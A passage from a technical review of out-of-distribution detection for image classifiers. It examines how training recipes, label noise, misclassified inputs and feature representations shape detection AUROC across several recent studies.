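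They also tested four Vision Transformers, whose architecture is very different from that of the ResNets. The transformers were more accurate but no better at detection. Distance-based scores again held up fairly well, while detectors that reshape the features got much worse. Unlike the transformer in Vaze and colleagues' study, these four were trained only on ImageNet-1K, so the comparison is cleaner. Four networks are still too few to establish a trend among transformers.

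### Label smoothing and mixup

The TorchVision 2 network in the table above is the second version of ResNet-50 from TorchVision, a library of pretrained networks. In *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025) found that this version was more than 4 points more accurate than the old one, but its AUROC was about 12 points lower. They saw similar losses in the new versions of other architectures, including transformers, and tried to identify which part of the training recipe was responsible.

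They trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Starting from the old recipe, they added one ingredient of the new recipe at a time and used the maximum logit as the score. Most ingredients made little difference:

- erasing random patches of the images
- applying random distortions
- training for longer
- adjusting weight decay, a penalty on large weights
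- averaging the network's weights over the course of training

Label smoothing and mixup were the exceptions, and both lowered AUROC considerably. Mixup, for example, raised accuracy from 86.4% to 86.9% but lowered AUROC from 87.0% to 84.0%. With nearest-neighbour distance as the score, no ingredient changed AUROC by more than about one point.

Label smoothing and mixup both change the targets that the network learns to match. Ordinary training uses a target y of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. With C classes, label smoothing replaces it with

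y_smooth = (1 − β) · y + β / C

where β is usually 0.1. With ten classes, the correct class then has a target of 0.91 and each of the others 0.01.

Mixup blends two training images, x and x′, and blends their targets in the same proportion:

x_mix = (1 − λ) · x + λ · x′

y_mix = (1 − λ) · y + λ · y′

If λ is 0.3, a picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog has a target of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog.

The effect on the logits follows from the cross-entropy loss. If a training step could adjust the logits directly, it would change each one in proportion to its target minus its current probability:

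change in zᵢ ∝ yᵢ − pᵢ

Suppose the network already gives the correct class a probability of 0.95. Ordinary training still raises that class's logit because its target is 1, while label smoothing lowers it because its target is 0.91. Ordinary training can keep widening the gap between the correct logit and the others indefinitely, because the probability never quite reaches 1. With label smoothing and ten classes, the loss is lowest when the gap is log(0.91 / 0.01), or about 4.5. For the blended picture, the loss is lowest when the gap between cat and dog is log(0.7 / 0.3), or only about 0.85.

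Xiong and colleagues prove that, in a single training step, label smoothing and mixup tend to raise the top logit by less than ordinary training does. The damage to detection comes from uneven shrinkage across images, since an equal drop in every logit would leave the order of the images, and so AUROC, unchanged. On ImageNet-200, both techniques reduced the top logit by a larger percentage for ID images than for OOD images. Random erasing and distortions hardly changed the top logit.

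An invented example shows how this can reverse the order. An ID image has a top logit of 12 and an OOD image has one of 10, so the maximum logit ranks them correctly. If a new recipe cuts the ID logit by 40% and the OOD logit by 20%, they become 7.2 and 8, and the OOD image now looks more familiar. In general, with positive logits s and fractional cuts r, the ID image stays ahead only if

s_ID / s_OOD > (1 − r_OOD) / (1 − r_ID)

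Here the right-hand side is 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.33. The ID logit of 12 is too small, because it is only 1.2 times 10. An ID logit of 15 would have been large enough.

Xiong and colleagues also prove that such a difference in shrinkage cannot improve AUROC and that the loss in AUROC grows with the difference. The proof assumes that shrinkage is larger for ID images, and their evidence for this is the measurement on ImageNet-200. A plausible reason is that training acts on ID images directly but affects OOD images only through the shared weights.

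### Retraining the last layer

If most of the damage is in the logits, retraining the layer that produces them should undo much of it. Xiong and colleagues call this repair AugDelete. They pass the training images through the trained network once, store their features, and retrain only the last layer on those features, with ordinary targets and no mixup. This takes little compute, and using even 10% of the training images gave a significant improvement.

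The table shows the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K. NNGuide combines the energy score with similarity to the nearest training images.

| | Old version | New version | New version with AugDelete |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy (%) | 76.2 | 80.9 | 80.3 |
| AUROC, maximum logit (%) | 83.0 | 72.8 | 83.1 |
| AUROC, ASH (%) | 84.0 | 53.5 | 81.7 |
| AUROC, nearest neighbour (%) | 80.6 | 79.9 | 79.9 |
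| AUROC, NNGuide (%) | 86.7 | 65.8 | 77.5 |

With AugDelete, the maximum logit recovers all of its lost AUROC, which is strong evidence that the last layer caused most of its problem. Its FPR@95 recovers only partly, falling from 85% in the new version to 63%, compared with 53% in the old one. NNGuide remains 9 points of AUROC below its old level. The features must therefore cause some of the loss. AugDelete doesn't change the features, so it cannot change the nearest-neighbour score at all.

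The repaired network is about 4 points more accurate than the old version, but its AUROC with the maximum logit is almost identical. Higher accuracy did not noticeably improve detection, even after the harm from the last layer was removed.

Other recipes can raise accuracy without lowering AUROC. RegMixup adds mixup's loss to the ordinary loss on unblended images instead of replacing it. On ImageNet-200, it raised accuracy from 86.4% to 87.6% and left AUROC at 87.0%, whereas plain mixup lowered AUROC by three points. In Krumpl and colleagues' data, RegMixup's AUROC averages 88.1% and plain mixup's 84.1%. Blended images therefore seem to do little harm if the network also trains on unblended images with full targets.

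Xiong and colleagues' recipe, AugRevise, drops label smoothing, adds a loss that keeps the logits of blended images below those of real ones, and then retrains the last layer. On ImageNet-200, it reached 87.7% accuracy and 87.9% AUROC, both better than the old recipe. Putting label smoothing back lowered both slightly.

### Why did label smoothing help Vaze and colleagues?

Label smoothing raised AUROC in Vaze and colleagues' TinyImageNet experiment, whereas Xiong and colleagues found the opposite. Both groups used the maximum logit, so the choice of detector cannot explain the difference.

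The amount of training data might explain why the two results differ. Vaze and colleagues trained a small network for 600 epochs on only 20 classes, or about 10,000 images, which is few enough for a network to memorise. Label smoothing may have limited the memorising enough to produce better features, and accuracy also rose. Xiong and colleagues trained for 100 epochs on far more images, where memorising is less of a risk and the shrinking logits may matter more.

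The OOD images also differed. Vaze and colleagues drew their hidden classes from the same collection as the known ones, while Xiong and colleagues averaged near-OOD and far-OOD sets. Krumpl and colleagues found that results vary less between training recipes on near-OOD images than on extreme and synthetic ones. On TinyImageNet, a modest improvement in features could therefore outweigh the damage to the logits, but on a broader test it might not.

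Both explanations are conjectures. Switching label smoothing on and off in each set-up, with the same OOD categories, would be a good test of them. For large networks, Xiong and colleagues' result is the better guide, because it comes from an experiment that changed one thing at a time and it fits the behaviour of the full-size TorchVision networks.

CutMix has had mixed results too. It helped a CIFAR-100 network detect handwritten digits in Li, Sha and colleagues' study, but the CutMix network was among the worst detectors of the 56 networks in Krumpl and colleagues' study.

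### A negative correlation from 2024

Wang and colleagues reported the negative correlation on large datasets from a comparison that included Outlier Exposure, which trains a classifier to give low confidence on a separate collection of outlier images. Outlier Exposure was the best method on the standard benchmarks but did poorly on large ones.

Krumpl and colleagues object that this study covered a narrow set of models, built around outlier exposure, and so missed the positive trend at lower accuracies. In their view, the earlier positive and negative findings are parts of a single curve, in which detection improves and then worsens as accuracy rises. The objection is fair, but a single curve oversimplifies their own data, in which networks with about 77.5% accuracy range from 79% to 90% in average AUROC. Whether a study finds a positive or negative correlation depends on which training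 recipes it includes as well as on how accurate the models are.

Wang and colleagues also found that scores sensitive to the length of the feature vector did consistently well at scale. The maximum logit is one of these scores, but it did poorly with TorchVision 2, which suggests that their finding holds only for training recipes that do not shrink that length.

### Networks trained on wrong labels

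Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, compared seven methods for training a classifier when some labels are wrong. In one test, they trained networks on CIFAR-100 with 50% random label noise, then used the energy score to detect OOD images. The near-OOD images came from CIFAR-10 and the far-OOD images from five other datasets. The table leaves out one method that reached only 58% accuracy.

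| Training method | ID accuracy (%) | Near-OOD AUROC (%) | Far-OOD AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProMix | 79.3 | 76.1 | 63.9 |
| UNICON | 77.6 | 75.7 | 76.1 |
| PSSCL | 77.0 | 77.4 | 73.2 |
| DivideMix | 75.6 | 76.8 | 60.4 |
| LongReMix | 75.5 | 76.2 | 72.5 |
| RRL | 74.6 | 47.8 | 56.6 |

RRL alone accounts for nearly all of the near-OOD range that Mao and colleagues emphasise (47.8% to 77.4%), and the other five methods are within two points of each other. The far-OOD results are more convincing because DivideMix and LongReMix are almost equally accurate but 12 points apart in AUROC, and the most accurate method, ProMix, is 12 points behind UNICON.

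Most of these figures come from single training runs, so small differences mean little. Across the whole benchmark, accuracy and AUROC still correlated at about 0.71. Results with naturally occurring label errors were mixed. On a dataset of food photographs, RRL was best at both classification and detection, despite its near-chance result above. On a dataset of animal photographs, UNICON was the best detector, but its classification accuracy was 71.7%, compared with 84.1% for the most accurate method.

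Mao and colleagues trace the failures to ID images that a network misclassifies with low confidence, because these images get scores similar to those of OOD images. In one comparison, they trained DivideMix with clean labels and with noisy ones. The noisy-label version made fewer ID errors, but its AUROC for separating those errors from OOD images was about 50% (chance level), compared with about 71% with clean labels.

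## How much of the link comes from the classifier's own mistakes?

A detector should accept every ID image, including those the classifier gets wrong. A misclassified image with a low familiarity score counts against the detector, and many misclassified images in Mao and colleagues' noisy-label networks had low scores. A more accurate classifier leaves fewer misclassified images to be confused with new classes, so AUROC can rise even if the new classes are no easier to recognise.

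### Splitting AUROC in two

AUROC compares a random ID input with a random OOD input. If a is the ID accuracy, the random ID input is correctly classified with probability a and a mistake with probability 1 − a. Averaging over the two cases gives

AUROC = a · C + (1 − a) · M

where C is the AUROC for correctly classified ID inputs against OOD inputs, and M is the AUROC for misclassified ID inputs against the same OOD inputs. This is exact for any score, classifier and test set.

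The toy set from the first section had ID scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.55, and an AUROC of 84%. Suppose the classifier mislabels only the input at 0.55. The four correctly labeled inputs score higher than the OOD input in 19 of their 20 pairs, so C is 95%. The mislabeled input scores higher in two of its five pairs, so M is 40%. Accuracy is 80%, so the formula gives 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 40% = 84%, as before.

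Krumpl and colleagues measured both parts across their 56 ResNet-50s. The table shows their figures for three scores and the formula's results at three levels of accuracy if C and M stay the same.

| AUROC (%) | C (correct vs OOD) | M (incorrect vs OOD) | Total at 76% accuracy | Total at 90% | Total at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.72 | 67.70 | 85.2 | 88.4 | 90.7 |
| Nearest neighbour | 89.13 | 83.96 | 87.9 | 88.6 | 89.1 |
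| GRAM | 89.67 | 89.66 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 89.7 |

Each extra point of accuracy raises AUROC by a hundredth of the gap between C and M. That is 0.23 points for MSP, 0.05 for nearest-neighbour distance and almost nothing for GRAM, which scores mistakes and correct answers alike.

Even for MSP, most of the error would remain if the classifier were perfectly accurate. At 76% accuracy, MSP's AUROC is 14.8 points short of 100%. Removing every classifier mistake would recover 5.5 of those points. The other 9.3 come from correctly classified images that score below some OOD images.

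MSP also has the highest C of the three. It trails the other two at 76% accuracy only because it performs poorly on inputs the classifier gets wrong. On these figures, it would overtake nearest-neighbour distance at about 91% accuracy and GRAM at about 95%.

These projections are only illustrations, because real training changes C and M as well as accuracy. In the toy set, suppose a better classifier labels the fifth input correctly but still gives it a score of 0.55. Accuracy rises to 100%, but AUROC stays at 84% because no score has changed. The formula still holds, since the low-scoring input joins the correct group and lowers C from 95% to 84%. Accuracy raises AUROC as projected in the table only if the newly correct images also get scores typical of correct ones. With MSP, many probably get higher scores, since training raises the probability of the right class. But newly correct images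 are often borderline cases, so assuming a fixed C is probably optimistic.

### How much of the measured gains can this explain?

When one network replaces another, the formula splits the change in AUROC into three terms:

change = (a₂ − a₁)(C₁ − M₁) + a₂(C₂ − C₁) + (1 − a₂)(M₂ − M₁)

The first term is the effect of having fewer mistakes. The other two measure how much better or worse the new network separates each group from OOD inputs.

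This allows a rough estimate for Vaze and colleagues' TinyImageNet experiment, where better training raised accuracy from 64.3% to 84.2% and AUROC from 69.6% to 83.0%, before they added an ensemble. Suppose the score did not separate mistakes from hidden classes at all, so that M was 50% throughout. C must then have risen from about 80% to 89%, and the first term comes to 6.1 points of the 13.4-point gain, or 7.8 points using the second network's gap between C and M instead of the first's. Under this assumption, fewer mistakes account for about half of the gain, and they account for less if M was above 50%. The rest comes from better separation between correctly classified images and hidden classes.

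The same calculation for Krumpl and colleagues' most accurate network shows how small this effect can be. Averaged over their detectors, C exceeded M by about 10 points. Moving from the baseline to the TorchVision 2 recipe raised accuracy by 4.7 points. The reduction in mistakes alone should therefore have added about half a point of AUROC, but average AUROC fell by almost 15 points. In the networks trained with mixup or CutMix, C and M were nearly equal for all detectors, so fewer mistakes would bring almost no benefit. This helps explain why accuracy stopped predicting detection once only the training recipe varied.

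### Classifiers trained on unreliable labels

In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) introduced the idea of measuring C and M separately. They studied how detectors cope when some training labels are wrong, as often happens with labels from crowd workers or shopping websites. They trained three small architectures on 22 sets of labels for CIFAR images and photographs of clothing. Four sets were clean, six had real human or web errors, and twelve had artificial errors. Three random seeds and two saved versions of each network gave 396 classifiers, on which they ran 20 detectors with seven OOD datasets.

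For MSP, the median M was about 50%, which is chance, and M was no higher for accurate classifiers than for inaccurate ones. Only four detectors had a median of 60% or more: GRAM, the Mahalanobis score, a multi-layer version of that score, and ViM, which combines features with logits. The other sixteen had medians of 55% or less. For every detector, M was related to accuracy weakly or not at all.

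This explains why MSP had the strongest correlation between accuracy and AUROC of all 20 detectors. When C is high and M is at chance, each additional mistake lowers AUROC a lot. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues therefore object to the advice that improving the classifier is enough to improve detection, because they think it overlooks that the detectors can't separate ID mistakes from OOD inputs.

Their data also show that accuracy alone does not explain differences in AUROC. With the same share of wrong labels in the same dataset, different patterns of label error led to similar accuracy but different AUROCs. Label errors spread evenly at random did the most harm. When the errors have no pattern, a classifier cannot learn which kinds of image to be unsure about, so it becomes less confident about all ID images, including those it gets right.

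Krumpl and colleagues agree that detectors do worse on mistakes, and that scores based only on the classifier's output suffer most. But their results are milder:

- MSP's M was 67.7%, well above chance.
- On the baseline network, all 21 detectors separated mistakes from OOD images better than chance.
- C and M rose and fell together across networks and detectors, with a Spearman correlation of 0.87, so a detector that did well on one group usually did well on the other.

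Krumpl and colleagues conclude that detectors do more than spot likely errors. Differences in training labels may explain much of their disagreement with the earlier study. Their networks were trained on ImageNet's ordinary labels, whereas 324 of the 396 classifiers in the earlier study were trained on label sets containing deliberate or known errors. Mao and colleagues' comparison is consistent with this explanation, since M was well above chance with clean labels and fell to chance with noisy ones.

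The weakness also appears without noisy labels. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024) tested a range of detectors on CIFAR-10, and all of them were much better at separating OOD images from correctly classified images than from misclassified ones. The paper's own detector needs misclassified training images to learn from. In a test on handwritten digits, it failed when training accuracy rose so high that few were left.

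### Do newer scores detect new classes any better?

According to the formula, a new score can raise AUROC in two ways. It can rank OOD images lower relative to correctly classified ones, which raises C, or it can give the classifier's mistakes higher scores, which raises M.

*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) looked for the source of the gain in the maximum logit. The study is named after its set of new-class images, which were hand-picked from the larger ImageNet database to differ from ImageNet-1K in content but as little as possible in style. It tested nine detectors with 13 convolutional networks on two tasks. In the usual task, the detector should accept all ID images and reject new classes. In the other, it should accept only correctly classified ID images and reject both misclassified ones and new classes. The study calls this failure detection, but it is broader than the failure detection described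 earlier, which involves only ID images. The table shows some of the results, including those for OpenImage-O, an older OOD set.

| AUROC (%) | OpenImage-O, reject new classes | OpenImage-O, reject mistakes too | ImageNet-OOD, reject new classes | ImageNet-OOD, reject mistakes too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 90.0 | 79.8 | 86.9 |
| Maximum logit | 87.9 | 89.2 | 80.5 | 84.1 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 88.5 | 79.9 | 83.1 |
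| ViM | 88.9 | 88.7 | 79.8 | 82.5 |
| ASH | 90.1 | 88.3 | 79.5 | 81.0 |

MSP is the worst of these five at the usual task on OpenImage-O but the best at the broader task on both sets. On ImageNet-OOD, the maximum logit scores 0.7 points higher than MSP at the usual task and 2.8 points lower at the broader one.

To explain the maximum logit's small advantage in AUROC, the study compared how it and MSP ranked each group of images. The two scores ranked the new-class images almost identically. MSP ranked correctly classified images slightly higher, while the maximum logit ranked misclassified images higher. The advantage therefore came from the misclassified images. Ranking them higher improves AUROC, but it means accepting more of the classifier's mistakes, which is the opposite of what most users would want.

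This breakdown covers only one newer score on one OOD set and explains only a small gain, so it does not show that ASH's 5.5-point lead on OpenImage-O has the same cause. But Krumpl and colleagues' figures fit the pattern, since nearest-neighbour distance and GRAM had higher overall AUROCs than MSP at ordinary accuracies but not a higher C.

### Should a system reject its own likely mistakes?

The usual OOD detection task rewards a detector for accepting an in-distribution (ID) image even when the classifier mislabels it. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) calls this counter-productive, since the purpose of a safety monitor is to stop wrong outputs. *TrustLoRA* (2025) similarly objects that OOD detection alone lets through mistakes on known classes. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues end by asking whether researchers should exclude ID mistakes from detection.

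Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, propose that a system should accept any input its classifier labels correctly and reject any other. It should always reject new classes, but whether it should accept an image with a covariate shift depends on the classifier. On ImageNet-R, which shows known objects in unfamiliar styles, an ordinary ResNet-50 was 36.2% accurate, while a ResNet-50 from CLIP, a model trained on pictures with their captions, was 60.6% accurate. Rejecting all these images would discard many correct answers, especially from CLIP, and accepting them all would let through many errors.

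Averly and Chao's definition also changes the threshold, which is set to accept 95% of the correctly classified ID inputs instead of 95% of all ID inputs. Mistakes tend to have low scores, so ignoring them allows a higher threshold, which rejects more OOD inputs. In the toy set, the threshold rises from 0.55 to 0.80 when only the four correct inputs have to be accepted. The share of OOD inputs accepted falls from 60% to 20%, even though the scores are the same.

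In Averly and Chao's tests of a ResNet-50 on eight sets of new classes, this change reduced the share of OOD images that each detector accepted. It helped MSP the most, bringing it level with more advanced scores. MSP also detected ID mistakes best on every network they tried. They found that more accurate classifiers usually rejected new classes better, but a ResNet-50 trained with TorchVision's newer recipe did not fit this pattern, and GradNorm, a gradient-based detector, did worse with stronger classifiers.

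The broader task has its own measurement problem. Let q be the share of OOD inputs among all the inputs that the system should reject, and let F be the AUROC for correctly classified ID inputs against misclassified ones. Then

AUROC for the broader task = q · C + (1 − q) · F

The result no longer rises automatically with accuracy, because the formula no longer contains M. But it does depend on q, and therefore on how many OOD images the experimenter happens to include. Krumpl and colleagues measured an F of 84.8% for MSP, 63.2% for nearest-neighbour distance and 50.0% for GRAM. If half of the rejects are OOD, the formula gives 87.7%, 76.1% and 69.9%. At 76% accuracy, GRAM is the best of the three on the usual task, but it is the worst on this measure.

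The right decision for an image now also depends on the classifier, so two classifiers are never tested on quite the same task. It can depend on luck too. If an image is so blurred that the classifier can only guess between cat and dog, the image should be accepted when the guess is right and rejected when it is wrong, and no score can reliably separate those two cases.

### One score or two?

A single score is a compromise because mistakes and new classes are unusual in different ways. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) compares the best possible rules for rejecting each. For ID mistakes, the rule is to reject an input x if the probability of its most likely class is low:

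reject if maxᵧ P(y | x) is small

For OOD inputs, the rule is to reject x if it is much less likely to come from the ID distribution than from the OOD one:

reject if p(x | ID) / p(x | OOD) is small

The first rule catches the fluffy dog that looks like a cat, and the second catches the airplane. The paper argues that training a model to separate ID from OOD inputs brings its confidence on correct and incorrect ID answers closer together, which often makes mistakes harder to detect.

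Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, trained a classifier to tell normal from abnormal electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They then made OOD versions of the test recordings by imitating faults such as a wrong sampling rate or swapped electrodes. These faults are covariate shifts, so each recording kept its correct label.

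Across 15 such distortions, MSP's AUROC was mostly between 45% and 59%. It was 38% for the most severe change of sampling rate, so the classifier tended to be more confident about those distorted recordings than about the originals. Among undistorted recordings, however, accuracy generally rose with MSP, except at the highest confidences. MSP was therefore useful for predicting ordinary mistakes, even though it was nearly useless for detecting distorted recordings.

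Their own OOD detector, SITN, had the opposite strengths. It uses a separate model that learns to convert normal-quality recordings into random noise, and flags a recording if the resulting noise has the wrong statistical properties. It detected the severe sampling-rate change with an AUROC of 99%, but was little help in predicting which undistorted recordings the classifier would get wrong. The table shows the results of using each detector alone, and then both together, on an equal mix of original recordings and copies with that distortion.

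| Method of rejection | Share of recordings accepted (%) | Accuracy on accepted recordings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 67.5 |
| MSP | 89.2 | 69.3 |
| SITN | 49.5 | 80.7 |
| SITN and MSP | 43.7 | 84.1 |

The combined system accepts fewer than half of the recordings, but half of all the recordings were distorted, and it accepts 86.9% of the undistorted ones. The table shows results for a distortion on which SITN does especially well and MSP especially badly, so the benefit would be smaller for many other faults.

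Li, Sha and colleagues tested the same idea on images. Their system accepts an input only if an OOD score and a confidence score both pass their thresholds. They measure its performance by the best balance that any pair of thresholds achieves between accepting correct answers and rejecting everything else. By this measure, two scores can never do worse than one, because a low enough threshold switches a score off. The measure is somewhat optimistic because they choose the thresholds using the test data, while a real system would have to choose them in advance. Adding an OOD score to MSP helped considerably with far-OOD images but only marginally with near-OOD ones.

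## What can a classifier with perfect accuracy still miss?

A detector that relies on a classifier with perfect in-distribution accuracy could still make many errors, because that accuracy doesn't depend on how the classifier handles out-of-distribution inputs.

### Two classifiers that agree on every cat and dog

Changing a classifier's logits on inputs that the ID distribution never produces does not change its ID accuracy. Two classifiers can therefore label every cat and dog correctly but give completely different outputs for airplanes.

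Here is an invented example with two features. "Snout" measures how far the front of the object sticks out, and "edges" measures how many long straight edges it has. Cats have snout values from 1 to 2, dogs have values from 4 to 5, and neither has any straight edges. An airplane has a snout value of 5, because of its nose, and an edges value of 6. Two classifiers compute the dog logit minus the cat logit as follows:

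classifier A: gap = 3 · (snout − 3)

classifier B: gap = 3 · (snout − 3) − edges

A positive gap means "dog" and a negative one means "cat". The further the gap is from zero, the higher the MSP.

| Invented input | Snout | Edges | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-nosed cat | 1 | 0 | 99.8% cat | 99.8% cat |
| Long-nosed dog | 5 | 0 | 99.8% dog | 99.8% dog |
| Airplane | 5 | 6 | 99.8% dog | 50% each |

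Both classifiers are 100% accurate and give identical probabilities for every cat and dog, so no test on in-distribution data could tell them apart. Yet the airplane's maximum softmax probability (MSP) is lower than every animal's under classifier B and at least as high as every animal's under classifier A.

Ordinary training favours classifier A. The loss changes a feature's weight in proportion to the feature's value, and the edges feature is zero in every training image. The loss therefore never changes the weight on edges, and weight decay shrinks it towards zero.

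In Tajwar and colleagues' example, classifier A would be even more confident about an airplane with an even longer nose. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) attributes the weak OOD detection of ordinary networks to this tendency, which arises because softmax training separates the classes but doesn't confine each one to a limited region.

Detection can still succeed, because real networks learn hundreds of features and some may respond to objects absent from training. A network that learned to detect straight edges to tell trucks from dogs could use them to reject an airplane. Experiments are needed to determine whether real classifiers behave more like A or B.

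### What the features leave out

Li and colleagues think using ordinary classifiers for OOD detection is a mistake in principle. They trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on the airplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10, then tested it on dogs. Its training hadn't required it to distinguish cats from dogs, and the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. In a similar test, a small network trained on cars and trucks labelled many dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as for real trucks.

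A network can separate so few classes without learning a wide range of features, so Li and colleagues also tested two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet-1K. The OOD images came from ImageNet-OOD, the Textures dataset and iNaturalist. For each combination of model and OOD dataset, they trained a linear classifier to separate ID features from OOD features and tested it on held-out images. They call this classifier an oracle because it learns from OOD examples that a real detector would not have.

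The oracle stands in for the best possible feature-based detector. If it cannot fully separate ID from OOD images, the features probably lack the information needed to do so. Li and colleagues call the gap between the oracle's AUROC and 100% "irreducible error". On the harder OOD sets, the oracle could not separate the images cleanly.

The oracle still did much better than the Mahalanobis score, so the features held information that the score did not use. To find out why, Li and colleagues restricted the score to a few directions in feature space. They chose the directions by running principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, on ID and OOD features together. They tried the top 32, 64, 128 and 256 directions and kept the number that gave the highest AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average and, for the transformers, closed nearly all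 of the gap to the oracle.

Irrelevant directions can make a new class much harder to detect. Suppose a network has 512 independent, normally distributed features, and a new class differs from the known ones in only one of them, by four standard deviations. Distance along that feature would detect the new class with an AUROC of 99.5%. The Mahalanobis score instead adds up the squared deviations in all 512 features. For ID images, the total averages 512 with a standard deviation of 32, and the new class raises the average by only 16, so AUROC falls to about 64%. Using only 32 features, including the one that differs, would raise it to about 88%.

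It is hard to choose the right directions without seeing any OOD data. In one of the transformers, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of those images but worsened it for textures and iNaturalist. Methods that try to discount irrelevant directions using only ID data, such as ViM, did little or no better than the plain Mahalanobis score on the transformers.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) independently measured a similar gap across three architectures and seven datasets, including scanned documents and newsgroup posts. A linear classifier trained with OOD examples reached AUROCs of 87% to 100%, and no detector fitted only to ID data matched it. The hardest new class was a newsgroup about Mac hardware. Every detector scored between 51% and 60% on it, while the classifier trained with OOD examples reached 88%.

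A wide gap between the detector and the oracle can also be a sign of a faulty test. Balachandran first saw one on a set of office documents, where a detector's AUROC on memos was 32.6% and the oracle's was 100%. The network had trained on memos, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. When Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, the detector's AUROC rose to 91.1%.

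### Which label, or any label?

Scores based on logits miss whatever the features leave out, and they also fail to separate two kinds of doubt. Li and colleagues call doubt about which known class fits best "label uncertainty" and doubt about whether any known class fits "OOD uncertainty". Either can be high while the other is low.

| | One class clearly ahead | Classes nearly tied |
|---|---|---|
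| ID | Clear photograph of a cat: rightly accepted | Cat and dog on one sofa: wrongly flagged |
| OOD | Airplane, with classifier A: wrongly accepted | Airplane, with classifier B: rightly flagged |

Many ImageNet-1K photographs contain objects from several classes, like the photograph of the cat and dog on the sofa. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these images and compared them with ImageNet-OOD. Logit-based scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 60%. MSP reaches about 80% in ordinary tests on ImageNet-OOD, which use all kinds of ID images.

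A classifier with perfect accuracy can still have a low maximum softmax probability (MSP) on images that fit more than one label. Suppose both "cat" and "dog" apply to a picture, but the official label is "cat". A network that gives "cat" 51% and "dog" 49% is correct, but its MSP is only 51%. Training it to be 99% confident in "cat" would raise the MSP but misrepresent the picture.

A classifier can also assign high confidence to images from new classes. On the "striped" category of Textures, the logit-based scores did no better than chance. But about a fifth of the images in Textures overlap with ImageNet-1K classes, according to a figure cited in *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025). Some of the striped images may therefore show familiar objects, for which high confidence is appropriate.

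Across 14 networks and the three OOD sets, Li and colleagues found an average FPR@95 of 66.5% for MSP. The averages for the maximum logit, the energy score and entropy (how evenly the probabilities are spread) were also above 60%, so all four methods accepted most OOD images as familiar, on average.

These averages show that failure is common, but failure rates can vary widely with the training recipe. Li and colleagues report an FPR@95 of 70.0% for a ResNet-50 on iNaturalist with the maximum logit. Krumpl and colleagues measured 30.6% for the same architecture with its original training recipe, and 77.5% with TorchVision's newer one. A difference in recipe could easily be the main reason the two studies' results differ, though they may also have used different iNaturalist images.

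Li and colleagues found similar failures in a language model, and they argue that neither larger networks nor generative models remove the underlying problem.

### Missing what is familiar

In 2022, Dietterich and Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis, which holds that scores such as the maximum logit work mainly because new objects lack familiar features, not because the network detects anything new in them.

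The network learned its features to recognise the known classes. A new object usually activates fewer of them, so its top logit is lower. This would also explain the shorter feature vectors that Vaze and colleagues saw for hidden classes. In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, an image of a known class had about ten features with an activation above 1, compared with about six for an image of a hidden class.

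The two researchers also tested the idea on photographs from PASCAL VOC, a dataset that marks the outline of each object. They trained a network on eight classes, including boats, dogs and trains, and withheld seven others, including cars, cats and sofas. To tell which features responded to the object and which to the background, they blurred the object in each picture and recorded which features changed. They then compared each feature's contribution to the top logit with its usual contribution for the known class.

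In the hidden-class image with the lowest maximum logit, the features together contributed about 7.5 less than usual. About 6.2 of that drop came from features that normally signal the known object but were weaker than usual, and only 0.13 came from features that respond to an object and count against the class. Across all 857 hidden-class images, the weakness of the familiar features accounted for virtually all the variation in the score.

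The hypothesis predicts several kinds of error:

- **A partly hidden familiar object should cause a false alarm.** When the researchers blurred the known objects, AUROC fell from 67.1% to 54.0%. Blurring is an extreme way of hiding an object, but the effect was in the predicted direction.
- **A new object next to a familiar one should go unnoticed.** A dog beside an unknown machine still supplies all the features of a dog, so the maximum logit stays high. The researchers did not test this case.
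- **A new class that shares many features with a known one should pass as familiar.** *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap".

If detection depends on the absence of familiar features, making those features more specific to their classes should improve it. The researchers trained one network on ten CIFAR-100 classes and another on the same ten plus 80 more, then tested how well each detected images from the ten remaining classes. The detection score used only the logits of the original ten classes. AUROC was 75.7% for the first network and 88.6% for the second.

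The familiarity hypothesis fits these results well, but they don't show where the evidence of novelty is lost. The features might not respond to new content at all, or they might respond without changing the last layer's output.

Rabinowitz and colleagues argue for the second explanation. Each class has weights close to zero for many features that matter mainly for other classes. If classifier A multiplies an edges value of 6 by a weight of zero, the edges don't affect the logit, even though the feature vector still contains them. For one ImageNet class, they compared 40 familiar images with the 40 unfamiliar images that the network assigned to it most confidently. The average logits were close, at 8.96 and 8.14, although the feature vectors looked quite different.

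The COSTARR score uses the features both before and after the network multiplies them by the class weights. It joins both into one vector, measures the similarity between this vector and the average vector for the predicted class, and multiplies the result by a rescaled maximum logit. In tests on five architectures, it did better than the maximum softmax probability and the maximum logit on every set of new-class images.

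The experiments that remove parts of the score give mixed support for the explanation. The table shows results on NINCO, a set of new-class images checked by hand for ImageNet objects. The measure is higher when a system labels ID images correctly and rejects new-class images. Hiera-H is a large vision transformer.

| Score | ResNet-50 | Hiera-H |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.664 | 0.760 |
| Similarity after weighting only | 0.365 | 0.807 |
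| Similarity before weighting only | 0.681 | 0.809 |
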